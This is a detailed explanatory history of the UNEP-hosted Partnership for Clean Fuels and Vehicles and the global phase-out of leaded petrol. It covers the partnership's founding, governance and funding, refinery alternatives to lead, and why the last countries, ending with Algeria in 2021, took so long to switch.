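# The Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles and the Global End of Leaded Petrol

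## Leaded petrol in 2002 and how the partnership was set up

The Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles (PCFV) is a voluntary alliance of governments, companies, international organisations and campaign groups that promotes cleaner fuels and vehicles in poorer countries. Its founders launched it in September 2002 at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) runs its secretariat from Nairobi. Its first and best-known campaign aimed to end the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles worldwide. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021, and UNEP announced the following month that the campaign had met its goal (*Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021). Some small piston-engine aircraft and racing cars still burn leaded fuel.

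*Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011) gives the most detailed account of how the partnership came about. Two consulting firms wrote it for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a founding partner, and the US government was the largest donor. These ties are a reason to discount the report's praise, but less of a reason to doubt its dates, rules and sums of money.

### Why petrol contained lead, and why rich countries took it out

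The lead came from tetraethyl lead (TEL), a compound that refiners began adding to petrol in 1922 to raise its octane. Octane measures how well petrol resists "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early in the engine. An engine running on high-octane petrol can compress the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark, and so get more power from the same amount of fuel. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

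People knew early that the additive was dangerous to handle. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, recount how workers exposed to TEL at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill in the 1920s. Four in five of the sick had convulsions, and five died. Production paused briefly. The harm to everyone else took far longer to establish because the doses were small and nearly everyone was exposed. Lead leaves the exhaust pipe as fine particles, most of which settle near the road on soil, dust, water and crops. People breathe it in or swallow it, and their bones and tissues store it for years.

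Lead lowers children's intelligence, shortens their attention spans and makes them more likely to fail at school. In adults, it raises blood pressure and contributes to kidney disease, heart disease and stroke. Researchers have found no safe level of exposure.

Petrol's share of this lead is a little less certain than the campaign's literature suggests. In the World Bank's proceedings of a 2001 conference in Dakar, Dieter Schwela of the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that leaded petrol accounted for 80–90% of the lead in the air of countries that still used it. UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* puts petrol's share of all human exposure to lead at 90% or more, which is a stronger claim because people also take in lead from old paint, water pipes, glazed pottery and battery recycling.

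Even so, the evidence linking lead in petrol to lead in blood is strong. Between 1976 and 1995 the average blood lead level in the United States fell by more than 90%. In the late 1970s almost four in five American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), and by the early 1990s fewer than one in twenty did. The country also banned lead from house paint and plumbing supplies, so petrol does not explain the whole decline, but blood lead closely followed the reductions in petrol lead year by year. Angrand and colleagues added 38 reports to an earlier review of 17 studies and found the same association across the continents. Some places did not fit this pattern. In Mumbai the concentration of lead in petrol halved between 1985 and 1995 while blood lead hardly changed, but drivers there were burning about twice as much petrol by the end, so the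 total amount of lead stayed much the same. In China blood lead fell although petrol already contained little lead, presumably because other sources were shrinking.

The United States first moved towards unleaded petrol more because of smog than because of lead poisoning. In 1970 Congress required a 90% cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, and manufacturers met the requirement with the catalytic converter, which turns carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead coats the catalyst and keeps the exhaust from reaching it, and even a minute amount impairs the converter. Cars with converters therefore needed unleaded petrol, which reached American filling stations in 1974, a year before converters became common.

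Angrand and colleagues give equal weight to protecting catalytic converters and preventing lead poisoning in children as motives for the rules that EPA imposed from 1975. EPA's evaluators put more stress on the converters, and one official told them that the full extent of the harm to children became clear only towards the end of the process. Both motives applied by the time the American ban on leaded petrol for motor vehicles took full effect in 1996. Western European countries introduced unleaded petrol in the late 1980s, and many were still phasing out leaded petrol at the turn of the century. UNEP's statement that most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s is hard to reconcile with those dates.

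### Who still used it in 2002

UNEP counts 117 countries that still used leaded petrol when the partnership began, and 86 that the partnership went on to support. The other 31 switched without its help. Press reports often confuse the two figures, probably partly because the UN Secretary-General did. Guterres (2021), in *Secretary-General's message on the global phase-out of leaded petrol*, said that 86 countries were still using leaded fuel when the campaign began, and Euronews (2021) repeated his figure.

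Even the figure of 117 is uncertain. UNEP's *An Overview of the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles (PCFV)* (2014) gives 82 countries for September 2002 without explaining the difference, and EPA's evaluators wrote only of "over 100". Part of the gap might arise because the sources counted dual countries, which sell both leaded and unleaded petrol, differently.

The count is clearer for sub-Saharan Africa. The evaluators put 49 of the world's "leaded" countries there, about half of the total. That is one too many, because according to UN News' *In environmental milestone, Sub-Saharan Africa free of leaded fuel*, the region had 49 countries in all and only Sudan was fully unleaded. Sudan had never added lead and sold low-octane petrol instead. Drivers in South Africa, Namibia and Botswana could buy some unleaded petrol, but almost nobody else in the region could.

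A count of countries also understates the shift to unleaded petrol. By 2001 more than 80% of the petrol sold worldwide was unleaded, according to the World Bank. China, India, Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines and all of Central America had switched or were about to. The many remaining markets were mostly small, and their petrol was often heavily leaded. Most sub-Saharan countries allowed about 0.8 grams of lead per litre.

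### From Dakar to Johannesburg

The World Bank started a programme on air pollution in African cities in 1998, with lead as an early priority. On 26–28 June 2001 it held a conference with EPA, UNEP and the oil industry in Dakar, Senegal, attended by almost 200 people. They split into five working groups, each covering a group of neighbouring countries served by the same refineries. Every working group concluded that its region could phase out leaded petrol by 2005.

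In the resulting Dakar Declaration, participants from 25 sub-Saharan countries agreed to work for a complete phase-out "as soon as possible, latest by 2005". They recommended limiting the average lead content to 0.4 grams per litre by 2002 and 0.2 grams by 2003. They also called for common fuel standards among neighbouring countries and a public information campaign. The signatories were officials, business people, academics and campaigners. The World Bank noted at the time that national governments had yet to accept the plans, though later accounts tend to describe the declaration as a promise by African states.

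Frank Sprow, an ExxonMobil executive, gave the opening speech and also spoke for the International Petroleum Industry Environmental Conservation Association (IPIECA). He said that when Exxon and Mobil merged, they compared their operations with the new company's standards of conduct and found that selling leaded petrol was inconsistent with them. He wanted lead removed because it ruined catalytic converters and was bad for health, but the official IPIECA position, which he read aloud, mentioned only the converters. He added that malaria and HIV/AIDS probably did much more harm in many parts of Africa, but that petrol was the industry's own product and the remedy was known.

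More regional workshops followed, including a round at UNEP's headquarters in Nairobi in June 2002. By then the same group was preparing for the Johannesburg summit. The US government, UNEP, IPIECA, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC, an American campaign group) and several oil companies drew up a plan to extend the African effort to the rest of the world and expand it to cover sulphur in fuels and cleaner vehicles.

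The founders chose a "Type II" partnership, a voluntary arrangement announced at the summit rather than an agreement negotiated between governments. More than 200 of these were launched in Johannesburg, and the US government was among their keenest advocates. An NGO partner later told EPA's evaluators that frustration with treaties had been growing, because waiting for every nation to agree took too long and agreement did not guarantee action. A partnership could begin with the countries that wanted help. Another NGO partner recalled less of a strategy, saying that the group had started by asking how to pass on what rich countries had learned and had arrived at a partnership "fairly organically".

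It helped that hardly anyone still had to be forced to give up leaded petrol. An industry partner told the evaluators that by 2000 policymakers, carmakers and oil companies all agreed that lead was toxic and that refiners could remove it fairly cheaply. The British firm Octel, later called Innospec and by 2011 the only remaining maker of TEL, had an obvious interest in leaded petrol and took no part in the partnership. The founders did not have to persuade governments of the aim either. The plan that governments negotiated at the summit also called for a rapid global phase-out of leaded petrol, as the United Nations noted in 2003, but it lacked an organisation to carry this out.

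The partnership looked more American at its launch than it did later. Oil & Gas Journal's *World Summit highlights wide range of clean energy proposals* (2002) described EPA as its leader. When an American trade body for engine makers joined on 29 August, The Auto Channel's *EMA Joins International Partnership to Encourage Cleaner Fuels and Vehicles* (2002) presented the partnership as one of several US-backed projects. EPA's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced it with UNEP's executive director, Klaus Töpfer, and other ministers. BP, Honda, Canada, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands and Italy endorsed it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2002). The American Petroleum Institute supported the goals but warned Whitman in a letter against a single approach for all countries. The World Resources Institute, a Washington research organisation, declined EPA's invitation, although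 its president praised the new partnerships in general that same month. The institute was listed as a partner by 2011.

### The rules adopted in The Hague

The partners first met in November 2002 and asked UNEP to set up a secretariat, the Clearing House, which began work in Nairobi in February 2003. They spent most of the next year negotiating a short set of rules and adopted them in The Hague on 11–12 December 2003.

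Any government, international organisation, industry body, campaign group or university could join if it supported the mission statement. Individual experts could join as associates without a vote. Members paid no fee and had no specific obligations. Decisions passed by consensus, which the rules defined as the absence of substantial objections. Changing the rules required three-quarters of all partners to vote in favour by e-mail within 30 days.

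An advisory group of volunteers, meant to represent the different kinds of partner equally, prepared the budget and work plan, reviewed applications and settled disputes. Smaller working groups dealt with technical questions. Their reports went to all members for 30 days of comment and carried a notice that they did not necessarily reflect every partner's views, so oil companies and campaign groups could accept the same report without agreeing with all of it.

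Members could use what they heard at a meeting, but could not reveal who had said it or that it came from the meeting. The partners also decided against official checks on countries that declared themselves unleaded, because they feared this would drive those countries away.

Some partners worried that free and open membership would attract members who contributed nothing, or that one industry would fill the meetings with its own people and steer the decisions. EPA's interviewees said that neither had happened. One of them suspected that the numbers stayed manageable because some members lost interest after joining, and later figures are consistent with this. The partnership listed 118 members in 2011. After a relaunch in 2012, it asked all of them to confirm their membership, and UNEP reported that 72 had done so by April 2014. UNEP's web page *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* gives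 the figure as 73.

### What each partner brought, and what it cost

UNEP had no fuel to sell, and ministers would listen to it even if their governments might have distrusted an American agency or an oil company. Its staff, led by Rob de Jong, ran the Clearing House. They organised workshops, published maps of which countries had switched, and passed on donors' money in small contracts, often of $35,000 or less, which limited the paperwork. The Clearing House was neutral between the partners, but UNEP was itself a partner with its own views and privately lobbied governments against leaded petrol. Interviewees thought it managed both roles well.

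EPA supplied much of the money, along with staff, translations, regional contacts and technical training. Some of its officials were glad that people came to see the partnership as an international effort rather than an American one.

Oil companies and IPIECA knew how refineries and supply chains worked, and could tell ministers what a switch to unleaded petrol would involve. Industry partners also gave the Clearing House access to a commercial database of fuel quality, so it could compare governments' claims with market data. The American trade association for makers of emission controls belonged to the core group from the start and argued in print against lead. Its members had a commercial interest in ending leaded petrol, because catalytic converters do not work with it.

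NRDC was the most prominent campaign group at the global level. Local groups did much of the public work. For example, the Lawyers' Environmental Action Team ran an awareness campaign in Tanzania in 2005. In Kenya, the partnership and an industry body, the Petroleum Institute of East Africa, trained 346 petrol station attendants in the four largest cities. Governments, refiners and importers in each country were responsible for deciding to ban lead and carrying out the ban. EPA's evaluators acknowledged that the same people would have been in a position to act without the partnership.

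The partnership ran on little money. In 2003 the partners had pledged nearly $500,000, according to the United Nations. By November 2011 the partnership had received about $11.4 million for its three campaigns on lead, sulphur and vehicles. About $6 million of that was for the lead campaign, which had reached 77 countries by the end of 2009, an average of less than $80,000 per country. The US government gave the most, followed by UNEP and the European Union. ExxonMobil was eighth on the list of donors and IPIECA ninth.

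The total includes UNEP's in-kind contributions but not other partners' time and travel, what refineries spent on making unleaded petrol, or the billions of dollars that carmakers had spent decades earlier on vehicles with converters. The $6 million paid for persuasion, advice and coordination, and it achieved as much as it did because others had already paid for the technology.

### The critics, and how typical the partnership was

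Many people at the time saw the Type II partnerships as a way for governments to escape binding duties. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the former UN Secretary-General, said in 2003 that many developing countries looked on them with a "jaundiced eye". Some environmental groups and American state regulators told Oil & Gas Journal that this partnership's founding declaration was a paper exercise because it had no targets.

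They described the text accurately. The mission statement committed the partners to helping countries draw up plans for ending leaded petrol, but it set no date and placed no duty on any government. The only deadline in 2002 was the Dakar deadline, which covered one region. The partners set a global target of 2008 only in 2005, when they could already see that Africa would meet its own deadline. The confidentiality rule and the lack of official checks also lent some support to the wider worry that voluntary partnerships are not accountable to anyone outside them.

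The partnership had an ordinary structure. EPA's evaluators found the same basic parts, a mission statement, an advisory body, a secretariat and working groups, in the Stop TB Partnership, the Forest Stewardship Council and others. Many of the people they interviewed called the partnership one of the most effective of its kind, but the evaluators had chosen the 41 interviewees for their involvement in or knowledge of the campaign, and had assumed from the start that it succeeded. They also looked briefly for evidence on how voluntary partnerships had performed overall, and concluded that specialists had no strong sense of the answer. Without that baseline, nobody can say how far this partnership exceeded the average of the Johannesburg partnerships. It did start with advantages that few of the others could have shared: a single product to remove, tested substitutes, and an oil industry that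 already wanted to be rid of that product.

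## How a country switches to unleaded petrol

How hard it is to give up leaded petrol depends mostly on whether a country imports its petrol or refines it. An importer orders unleaded petrol instead, and flushes the leaded petrol out of its tanks and distribution system before adding the new fuel. EPA's evaluators report that some countries finished in a few weeks. Unleaded petrol also became easier to buy as more countries switched.

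A country that refines its own petrol can stop adding TEL at once, and the lead still in the system then disappears over several months. But its petrol will be short of octane. If the refinery cannot make up the difference quickly, the country can sell both leaded and unleaded petrol for a few years before withdrawing the leaded grade, though this requires separate tanks and pumps. The whole process took a few months in Egypt and more than 15 years in the United States. A slow switch is cheaper for refiners, but people keep breathing lead in the meantime, which permanently damages children's intelligence.

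EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, a 1999 handbook for officials, advises countries that cannot switch overnight to cut the lead in all leaded petrol first and abolish the leaded grade at the end, as the United States and Mexico did. This order uses less lead because the first 0.1 grams in a litre raises octane the most, and each further addition does less. For the same octane, two litres of low-lead petrol therefore need less lead than one litre of heavily leaded petrol and one of unleaded. Western European countries mostly encouraged drivers to switch from leaded to unleaded instead.

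### Where the missing octane comes from

Lead typically adds 6 to 12 octane numbers. Petrol distilled straight from crude oil scores about 60 to 75 on the research octane scale, compared with about 91 for American regular unleaded. Adding 0.8 to 1.0 grams of lead per litre raises straight-distilled petrol to about 85. Many small, old refineries in developing countries made petrol this way, which helps to explain why African limits on lead were so high.

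Refineries fall into two broad groups. A "skimming" refinery separates crude oil by boiling point, cleans the resulting liquids and blends them. A "conversion" refinery can also crack the heavy, low-value part of the crude into petrol and diesel. Cracked petrol already has an octane of about 92, and refiners can turn the gases from cracking into alkylate, a blending component with an octane of about 97. Conversion refineries therefore have more ways to replace lead, and usually cheaper ones.

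The simplest skimming refineries have no equipment for raising octane. They usually add a catalytic reformer, which turns molecules of heavy naphtha, one of the liquids that go into petrol, into ring-shaped "aromatic" ones. This typically raises the liquid's aromatic share from 10% to 55% and its octane from about 62 to between 94 and 100. Running the reformer harder raises octane further but produces less petrol. It can also increase the amount of benzene, which causes cancer. EPA considered this harm minor compared with that of lead, and a government can cap the benzene content.

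Isomerisation similarly raises the octane of light naphtha, from about 66 to between 84 and 89, without adding aromatics. It turns straight chains of carbon atoms into branched ones, which knock less.

Some remedies need no new equipment. A refinery can buy better feedstock or import high-octane components to blend in. A government can also lower its octane standard if it is higher than the country's cars need. Most drivers gain nothing from high-octane petrol, according to EPA's guide, although sellers have taught them to associate it with quality.

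The guide works through an invented example. A refinery makes regular petrol with an octane of 73 and adds 0.7 grams of lead per litre to reach 85. Blending in 9% of imported high-octane components raises the octane by 2.3, and 15% of an additive called MTBE raises it by another 7.1. The refinery then needs only 0.1 grams of lead per litre for the last 2.5. It has cut its lead by 86% without building anything, at an extra cost of 1.5 US cents a litre in 1998 prices. Once new refinery units supply the octane, it needs no lead and the extra cost falls to 0.9 cents a litre.

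### Ethanol, MTBE and MMT

Adding 10% ethanol to petrol raises its octane rating from 87 to between 90 and 92. Brazil used a 22% blend for years, which let it do without lead while adding little new refinery equipment. But ethanol made from grain or sugar cane competes with food, and in the 1990s it was too expensive to use as fuel without heavy subsidies.

MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether), usually made from natural gas, was cheaper and gave a similar boost. But it dissolves in water and breaks down slowly, if at all, and leaking petrol stations in the United States contaminated groundwater with it. The health risk appeared small, but people can taste MTBE at 50 parts per billion, and by 1999 some Californians were calling for a ban.

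The most disputed substitute is MMT, which contains manganese. At the highest dose recommended by its maker, Ethyl Corporation, it adds only about 1.9 octane numbers, so it cannot replace lead on its own. In 1994 EPA refused to approve it for unleaded petrol because nobody could say whether the manganese in the exhaust was safe. Ethyl sued and won, and MMT became legal in American unleaded petrol in 1996. Carmakers argued that it damaged emission controls, but EPA did not accept this.

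The dispute continued as countries phased out lead. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wrote in about 2004 that Ethyl was trying to sell more MMT to refiners who no longer used lead to raise octane. It also cited new research by Yokel and Crossgrove suggesting that the brain is slow to clear manganese. Slow clearance is a reason for caution, but it does not establish that the small amounts in exhaust cause harm.

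The partners argued over whether the campaign should also target the additives that replaced lead, and decided to limit it to lead. EPA's evaluators say that most experts thought these substitutes were much less harmful than TEL, and that many refineries didn't need one.

### A refinery upgrade in stages

The Slovnaft refinery in Slovakia eliminated lead by combining several changes. It began as a skimming refinery with a reformer, and its owners rebuilt it in stages over roughly the decade to 1997. They first ran the reformer harder, which let them cut lead from 0.7 to 0.4 grams per litre. They cut it further by blending in MTBE and adjusting the distillation. Next they added a hydrocracker, which uses hydrogen to break heavy residue into lighter liquids. Reforming the petrol from this unit let them start selling a 95-octane unleaded grade. An isomerisation unit then supplied the remaining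 octane needed, and the refinery stopped using lead.

Russian projects from the same period give an idea of the cost. At the 300,000-barrel-a-day Perm refinery, a better catalyst raised the octane of the largest reformer's output from 91 to 99.5. The next round of work, including a hydrocracker, was expected to cost $340 million, and a later round another $290 million. At Omsk, a new reformer and an alkylation unit were to cost $55 million and be ready in 2000.

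These sums overstate the cost of removing lead, because demand for heavy fuel oil was falling and the refineries wanted to make more petrol and diesel from the same crude anyway. Refineries bear most of the cost of such work, though the evaluators note that greater efficiency often recovers that cost quickly. The partnership could not have financed the work, since it spent only about $6 million on the entire lead campaign, roughly a ninth of the Omsk budget.

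### What it costs, and what Thailand gained

Studies in the 1990s put the cost of removing lead at $0.01 to $0.03 per litre of petrol. By 2011, estimates ranged from less than $0.001 to $0.02. A driver who burns 1,000 litres a year would pay an extra $10 to $30 by the older estimates, and from less than $1 to $20 by the newer ones. Costs are highest where the petrol contains a lot of lead and the refinery is simple.

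Drivers also save on repairs, because the chemicals sold with TEL foul spark plugs and corrode exhausts and valves. EPA's guide estimates the saving at about $800 over the life of a car, enough to cover a cost of even $30 a year for 26 years. The estimate is based on hypothetical maintenance costs, and the saving would be smaller where mechanics charge less.

The partnership's workshops emphasized a study from Thailand that put the benefits of unleaded petrol at $280 million and the costs at $8 million. Chulalongkorn University and the Thai Pollution Control Department studied schoolchildren and traffic police in Bangkok. They counted the lifetime value of preventing intelligence loss in children, and reductions in high blood pressure, heart disease, stroke and early death among adults. Average blood lead in the traffic police fell from 28.14 µg/dL in 1993 to 5.58 in 2000.

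The ratio of 35 to 1 is uncertain. EPA's evaluators do not say how many years either sum covers, and they date the study to 1996 in one place and 2002 in another. Traffic police also spend their days in exhaust fumes, so their blood lead probably fell further than other people's. A 1993 estimate for Mexico City gives a much lower ratio, with $1,740 million in benefits against $717 million in costs. But the Mexican costs include catalytic converters for new cars, whose benefits go beyond lead. Both studies found that the benefits of removing lead exceed the costs, but neither supports a general ratio of benefits to costs.

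### How the partnership persuaded governments

The Clearing House usually began with a regional workshop. Officials, oil companies and campaigners could attend without joining the partnership or promising anything. They heard what lead does to children, what a switch costs, and which countries had already managed it. Some interviewees told the evaluators that this was the first hard evidence they had seen, but that was not true everywhere. Luc Gnacadja, a politician from Benin, told a UNEP briefing that airborne lead had topped his country's list of environmental health problems in 2000, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global campaign that ended leaded petrol can provide lessons*.

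American data did not convince some participants, who wanted figures from their own region, so the partnership gathered blood lead results from countries such as Ghana, Indonesia and Hungary. In Hungary, average blood lead fell from 22 to 6 µg/dL between 1985 and 1995, while lead in petrol fell from 0.7 to 0.15 grams per litre. Even so, several interviewees complained that too many examples came from the United States and Europe.

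Maps put some pressure on countries to switch, as sanctions might have done under a treaty. The Clearing House coloured each country as leaded, dual or unleaded, and showed the maps at meetings, in brochures and on its website, so officials could see their neighbours' progress. One interviewee said his country had moved faster because it did not want to be the last in its region. The partnership also asked ministers to commit to dates. In a paper published by UNECE (2007), the UN's economic commission for Europe, it asked senior European officials to endorse its deadline of the end of 2008.

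Within a country, the aim was to get everyone who could block the change to agree on an action plan. A one-day conference in Yemen in March 2007 is one example. *National Commitment Building to Phase out Leaded Gasoline in Yemen* (2012), published by the country's Social Fund for Development, lists two ministers, the head of a chamber of commerce and a UNEP official among the opening speakers. The participants then heard the results of blood lead tests from the capital, Sana'a.

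The Clearing House paid for much of the local work through small contracts. It signed 32 such agreements and memoranda between 2004 and 2009, including ones for a workshop in Burundi, a publicity campaign in Rwanda and help for a team drafting fuel standards in Malawi. It seldom asked UNEP's executive director to pressure a government, preferring to let national partners settle their own disputes even when this took longer.

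By 2009, when 13 countries still used leaded petrol, the Clearing House was tailoring its methods more closely to each country. It planned to send one country an expert to examine its refinery's options and the "perceived" bottlenecks. It planned to offer another a transport study that included fuel quality, which the government was likely to find more useful. A third country already sold only unleaded petrol but still needed a law requiring it.

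From 2004, EPA funded several kinds of help for Kenya. The partnership trained 346 petrol station attendants, whom drivers were likely to ask about the new fuel. The Clearing House worked with the national environment agency on a campaign on radio and television and in newspapers. It also tested people's blood for lead in and around Nairobi and compared the results with those from rural areas. A quarter of those tested had more than 10 µg/dL, then the WHO's threshold for action, and most of them lived in Nairobi. This pattern is consistent with petrol as the source, though other sources of lead are also more common in cities. The tests were too limited to show how many Kenyans were affected, but they gave the campaign a local figure.

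### The fear for old engines

The most persistent objection in most countries was that unleaded petrol would ruin old cars through valve seat recession. An engine's exhaust valves close against their seats thousands of times a minute. Without the deposit that lead leaves, specks of the seat can weld to the hot valve at high speed and under heavy load, then tear off when it opens. The specks form hard lumps that hammer and grind the seat away, and the engine may need major repairs within 10,000 km.

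Laboratory evidence supported the fear. *Valve Problems with Lead Free Gasoline* (1971), an engineering paper, reported that valve seats wore away 10 to 20 times faster without lead. The partnership set up a working group on the problem, which published a report in May 2004 and a shorter brochure. A columnist for General Aviation News (2012) consulted the report to see whether aircraft engines could do without lead, and concluded from it that the risk depends on the design of the cylinder head, valve and seat.

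Most cars on the road by then had hardened valve seats, which protected against recession. American manufacturers had generally used them since about 1970 and European ones since the early 1980s, and most vehicles in developing countries are second-hand imports. Older cars also fared better on the road than in the laboratory, because few of them run at high speed for long. Weaver (1986) reviewed the evidence in *The effects of low-lead and unleaded fuels on gasoline engines* and concluded that recession was unlikely to be a major problem even if all lead were removed from petrol. Several American studies covering thousands of vehicles found no maintenance problems attributable to unleaded petrol, and Brazil reported none either.

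Farm machinery is the main exception. *Effects of lead level on emissions and valve seat recession* describes tests on three tractor engines, a combine harvester engine and two truck engines. Only the faster-running engines suffered recession on unleaded petrol. Adding about 0.026 grams of lead per litre reduced the wear but did not always prevent it, although according to EPA's guide, 0.02 grams had been enough in laboratory tests. EPA also warned, in its *Report to the President and Congress on the need for leaded gasoline*, that medium- and high-speed farm engines with soft valve seats would wear excessively on unleaded fuel.

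Valve seat recession is a real fault, although the evaluators call it a myth. It affects a small group of hard-working engines, and it has remedies. A mechanic can fit hardened seats, which cost about $500 in the United States in the 1990s and less where labour is cheap. Lead-free additives also work. *Valve Seat Recession* (2000), a review of the data, found that low doses protect engines in most kinds of use and that severe conditions call for higher ones. The problem was a poor reason to keep lead in everyone's petrol, though it did justify advice to farmers and owners of old trucks.

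### Why sulphur is harder

The partnership next campaigned to reduce sulphur in fuel, which costs more than eliminating lead. Refiners add lead to petrol and can leave it out, but sulphur occurs naturally in crude oil and they have to remove it. Sulphur adds to the soot and other pollutants in exhaust and interferes with the devices that clean the exhaust. In December 2005, after long negotiations, the partners agreed on a target of no more than 50 parts per million (ppm) of sulphur in petrol and diesel.

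A refinery that lacks octane can buy components to blend into its petrol, but blending helps little with diesel that is very high in sulphur. To bring one litre from 5,000 ppm down to 50 ppm, a refiner would need to add 99 litres of sulphur-free diesel. The alternative is to install new equipment. The Asian Development Bank estimated in 2003 that reaching 50 ppm would require $374 million to $450 million in capital, depending on the refinery's existing equipment and its crude oil. The refinery has to raise this money upfront, though one estimate that the evaluators cite puts the benefits at about ten times the costs.

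By late 2011 ministers in all but one African country had accepted a sulphur limit of 50 ppm as a policy goal, but governments have been slower to meet it. In January 2015 the East African Community became the first group of countries on the continent to introduce low-sulphur standards, with limits of 50 ppm for diesel and 150 ppm for petrol. It lowered the petrol limit to 50 ppm in 2019.

The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Promoting Cleaner Fuels and Vehicles Worldwide* (2025) credits the partnership with helping more than 20 countries, home to over 1.7 billion people, to introduce diesel sulphur standards of 50 ppm or below since 2009. The campaign against leaded petrol supported 86 countries. According to UNEP, rich countries have moved to 10 ppm, while some fuel in developing countries still contains as much as 10,000 ppm, 200 times the partnership's target.

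## Which countries switched when, and what the partnership changed

Sub-Saharan Africa, then home to about 733 million people, switched to unleaded petrol in four and a half years. In mid-2001, Sudan was the only country in the region without leaded petrol. By the end of 2005, according to a 2007 EPA fact sheet, none of the region's 49 countries still refined or imported it.

According to UNEP's history of the campaign, its staff urged importing countries to buy unleaded petrol on the world market if local producers refused to make it. That gave African refineries a reason to change before they lost customers. Engineers among the partners worked out what IPIECA's technical director called "boutique solutions" for refineries in the region. UNEP also helped governments update their air pollution standards, many of which dated from colonial times. The World Bank continued to work in parallel,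 helping Ethiopia, Mali, Mauritania and Tanzania draw up plans.

The dates for other regions are rougher. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* puts the switch at 2003 for most of the former Soviet republics and the Middle East, and at 2007 for Asia-Pacific, though some countries in those regions took much longer. Latin America had mostly switched before the partnership's lead campaign was fully under way.

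### The missed target of 2008

When the partners chose 2008 as the global deadline, they knew some countries would probably miss it. They wanted a date close enough to hurry the others along. EPA allowed more time in its own strategic plan, which aimed to end leaded petrol in the "remaining 35 countries" by 2011.

The figure of 35 fits UNEP's lower count for 2002 better than its higher one, because subtracting the 48 African countries from 82 leaves 34. If the correct count was 117, another 34 countries outside the region must have switched by about 2006.

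Thirteen countries had not yet switched in 2009. The Clearing House's plans for them, which EPA's evaluators published with the names removed, describe very different situations. One government had committed to upgrading its refinery, and the money was available. Another expected to finish within weeks. In a third country, the Clearing House could not hold a workshop until security improved, and in a fourth it was still looking for contacts in the right ministries. Seven of the 13 had switched by January 2011, and then progress stopped for at least three years.

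| Date | Countries still selling leaded petrol |
|---|---|
| September 2002 | 117 or 82, depending on the count |
| About 2006 | 35 |
| 2009 | 13 |
| January 2011 | 6 |
| 2014 | 6 |
| 2016 | 3 (Algeria, Iraq and Yemen) |
| 2020 | 1 (Algeria) |
| After July 2021 | 0 |

### The last six countries

UNEP's 2011 leaflet *Lead in Petrol* lists the six countries that still sold leaded petrol. Afghanistan, Myanmar and North Korea sold leaded petrol, while Algeria, Iraq and Yemen sold both leaded and unleaded. By then, 99.9% of the petrol produced for vehicles worldwide was unleaded. EPA's evaluators expected all six countries to complete the switch "within the next few years".

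Six countries were still selling leaded petrol in 2014, according to Quartz. Three of them had stopped by 2016, Kannampilly reported for the news agency AFP in *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (2021). Iraq and Yemen followed sometime before 2020, leaving only Algeria. These last three countries took longest even though their drivers could already buy unleaded petrol.

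Jane Akumu, who worked on the campaign at UNEP, told Quartz that political difficulties had made these countries hard to lobby. UNEP wanted their governments to acknowledge the health risks, tax fuel so that unleaded petrol was cheaper, and ban imports of leaded petrol. A government needs working ministries and customs posts to do any of this, so war probably explains much of the delay in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen. War cannot explain all of it, because Yemen held its national conference on ending leaded petrol in 2007, years before its civil war, and still sold both leaded and unleaded petrol in 2011.

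North Korea's isolation made it hard to reach, but the officials UNEP's staff eventually met were eager to switch, according to Rob de Jong. The reasons for Myanmar's delay are less clear. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) groups Myanmar with North Korea and Afghanistan as poorer countries that found the change harder. Poverty is a weak explanation, because many very poor African countries had switched by 2006.

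### Innospec and the bribery cases

Innospec, the last maker of tetraethyl lead, lost a customer each time a country switched, and UNEP recalls "stiff resistance" from the company in some of the remaining markets.

Some of that resistance was criminal. As its market collapsed, Innospec bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to win orders, and it pleaded guilty in 2010, according to UNEP's account of American and British court records.

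The pleas establish that the company paid officials to keep buying TEL, but not how many years the payments delayed the switch to unleaded petrol. By January 2011, Indonesia was no longer a leaded or dual country, but Iraq still was, and it became one of the last three countries to phase out leaded petrol. The bribes may have contributed to Iraq's delay, but the country was also at war for much of this period, and the two causes are hard to separate.

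Algeria was Innospec's last legal market for lead additives for road petrol. Algeria's refineries began to phase out lead in about September 2020, and the market closed once they had stopped adding it.

### Why Algeria was last

Algeria exports oil and refines much of its own petrol, so it faced the octane problem that importers could avoid. Lebloub explains in a chemical engineering thesis at the University of Guelma that the country's usual blending components could hardly meet the octane standard without lead. The Skikda refinery solved this with a new unleaded grade containing MTBE.

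Algeria was also short of petrol. Ould Ahmed (2020) reported in *Algerian oil refinery restarts, kicking off fuel export plan* that the country's refineries produced 2.7 million tonnes in 2019, while it used about 4 million. One reason was that the Sidi Rezine refinery in Algiers had closed in 2018 so that a Chinese contractor could modernise it. It reopened in February 2020. Sonatrach, the state oil company, had renovated its other northern refineries too, and expected them to make the country self-sufficient that year.

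Petrol output rose to 3.4 million tonnes in 2020, and Sonatrach stopped importing petrol in August, according to Petroleum Africa's *Sonatrach Achieves Record Refining Production* (2021). The government announced the following month that the company would stop making leaded petrol.

This sequence suggests that Algeria waited until its own refineries could supply the whole market. The country was already importing about a third of its petrol in 2019 and could have bought more unleaded petrol abroad, as UNEP had urged African importers to do. But that would have meant spending more on imports, which the government was trying to end. The delay was partly technical and partly a decision to protect domestic production.

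Reports of Algeria's timetable conflict. Siouani (2021), in an Algerian economics journal, describes a plan by the state distributor, Naftal, to replace both leaded grades with unleaded ones in September 2020. In October 2020, SGS Inspire's *ALGERIA* (2020) reported that the Ministry of Industry would withdraw only the 96-octane leaded grade from 2021 and keep the 89-octane one on sale. Fuels & Lubes reports that the energy ministry had planned to let Sonatrach sell leaded petrol until the end of 2021, but that stocks ran out by July.

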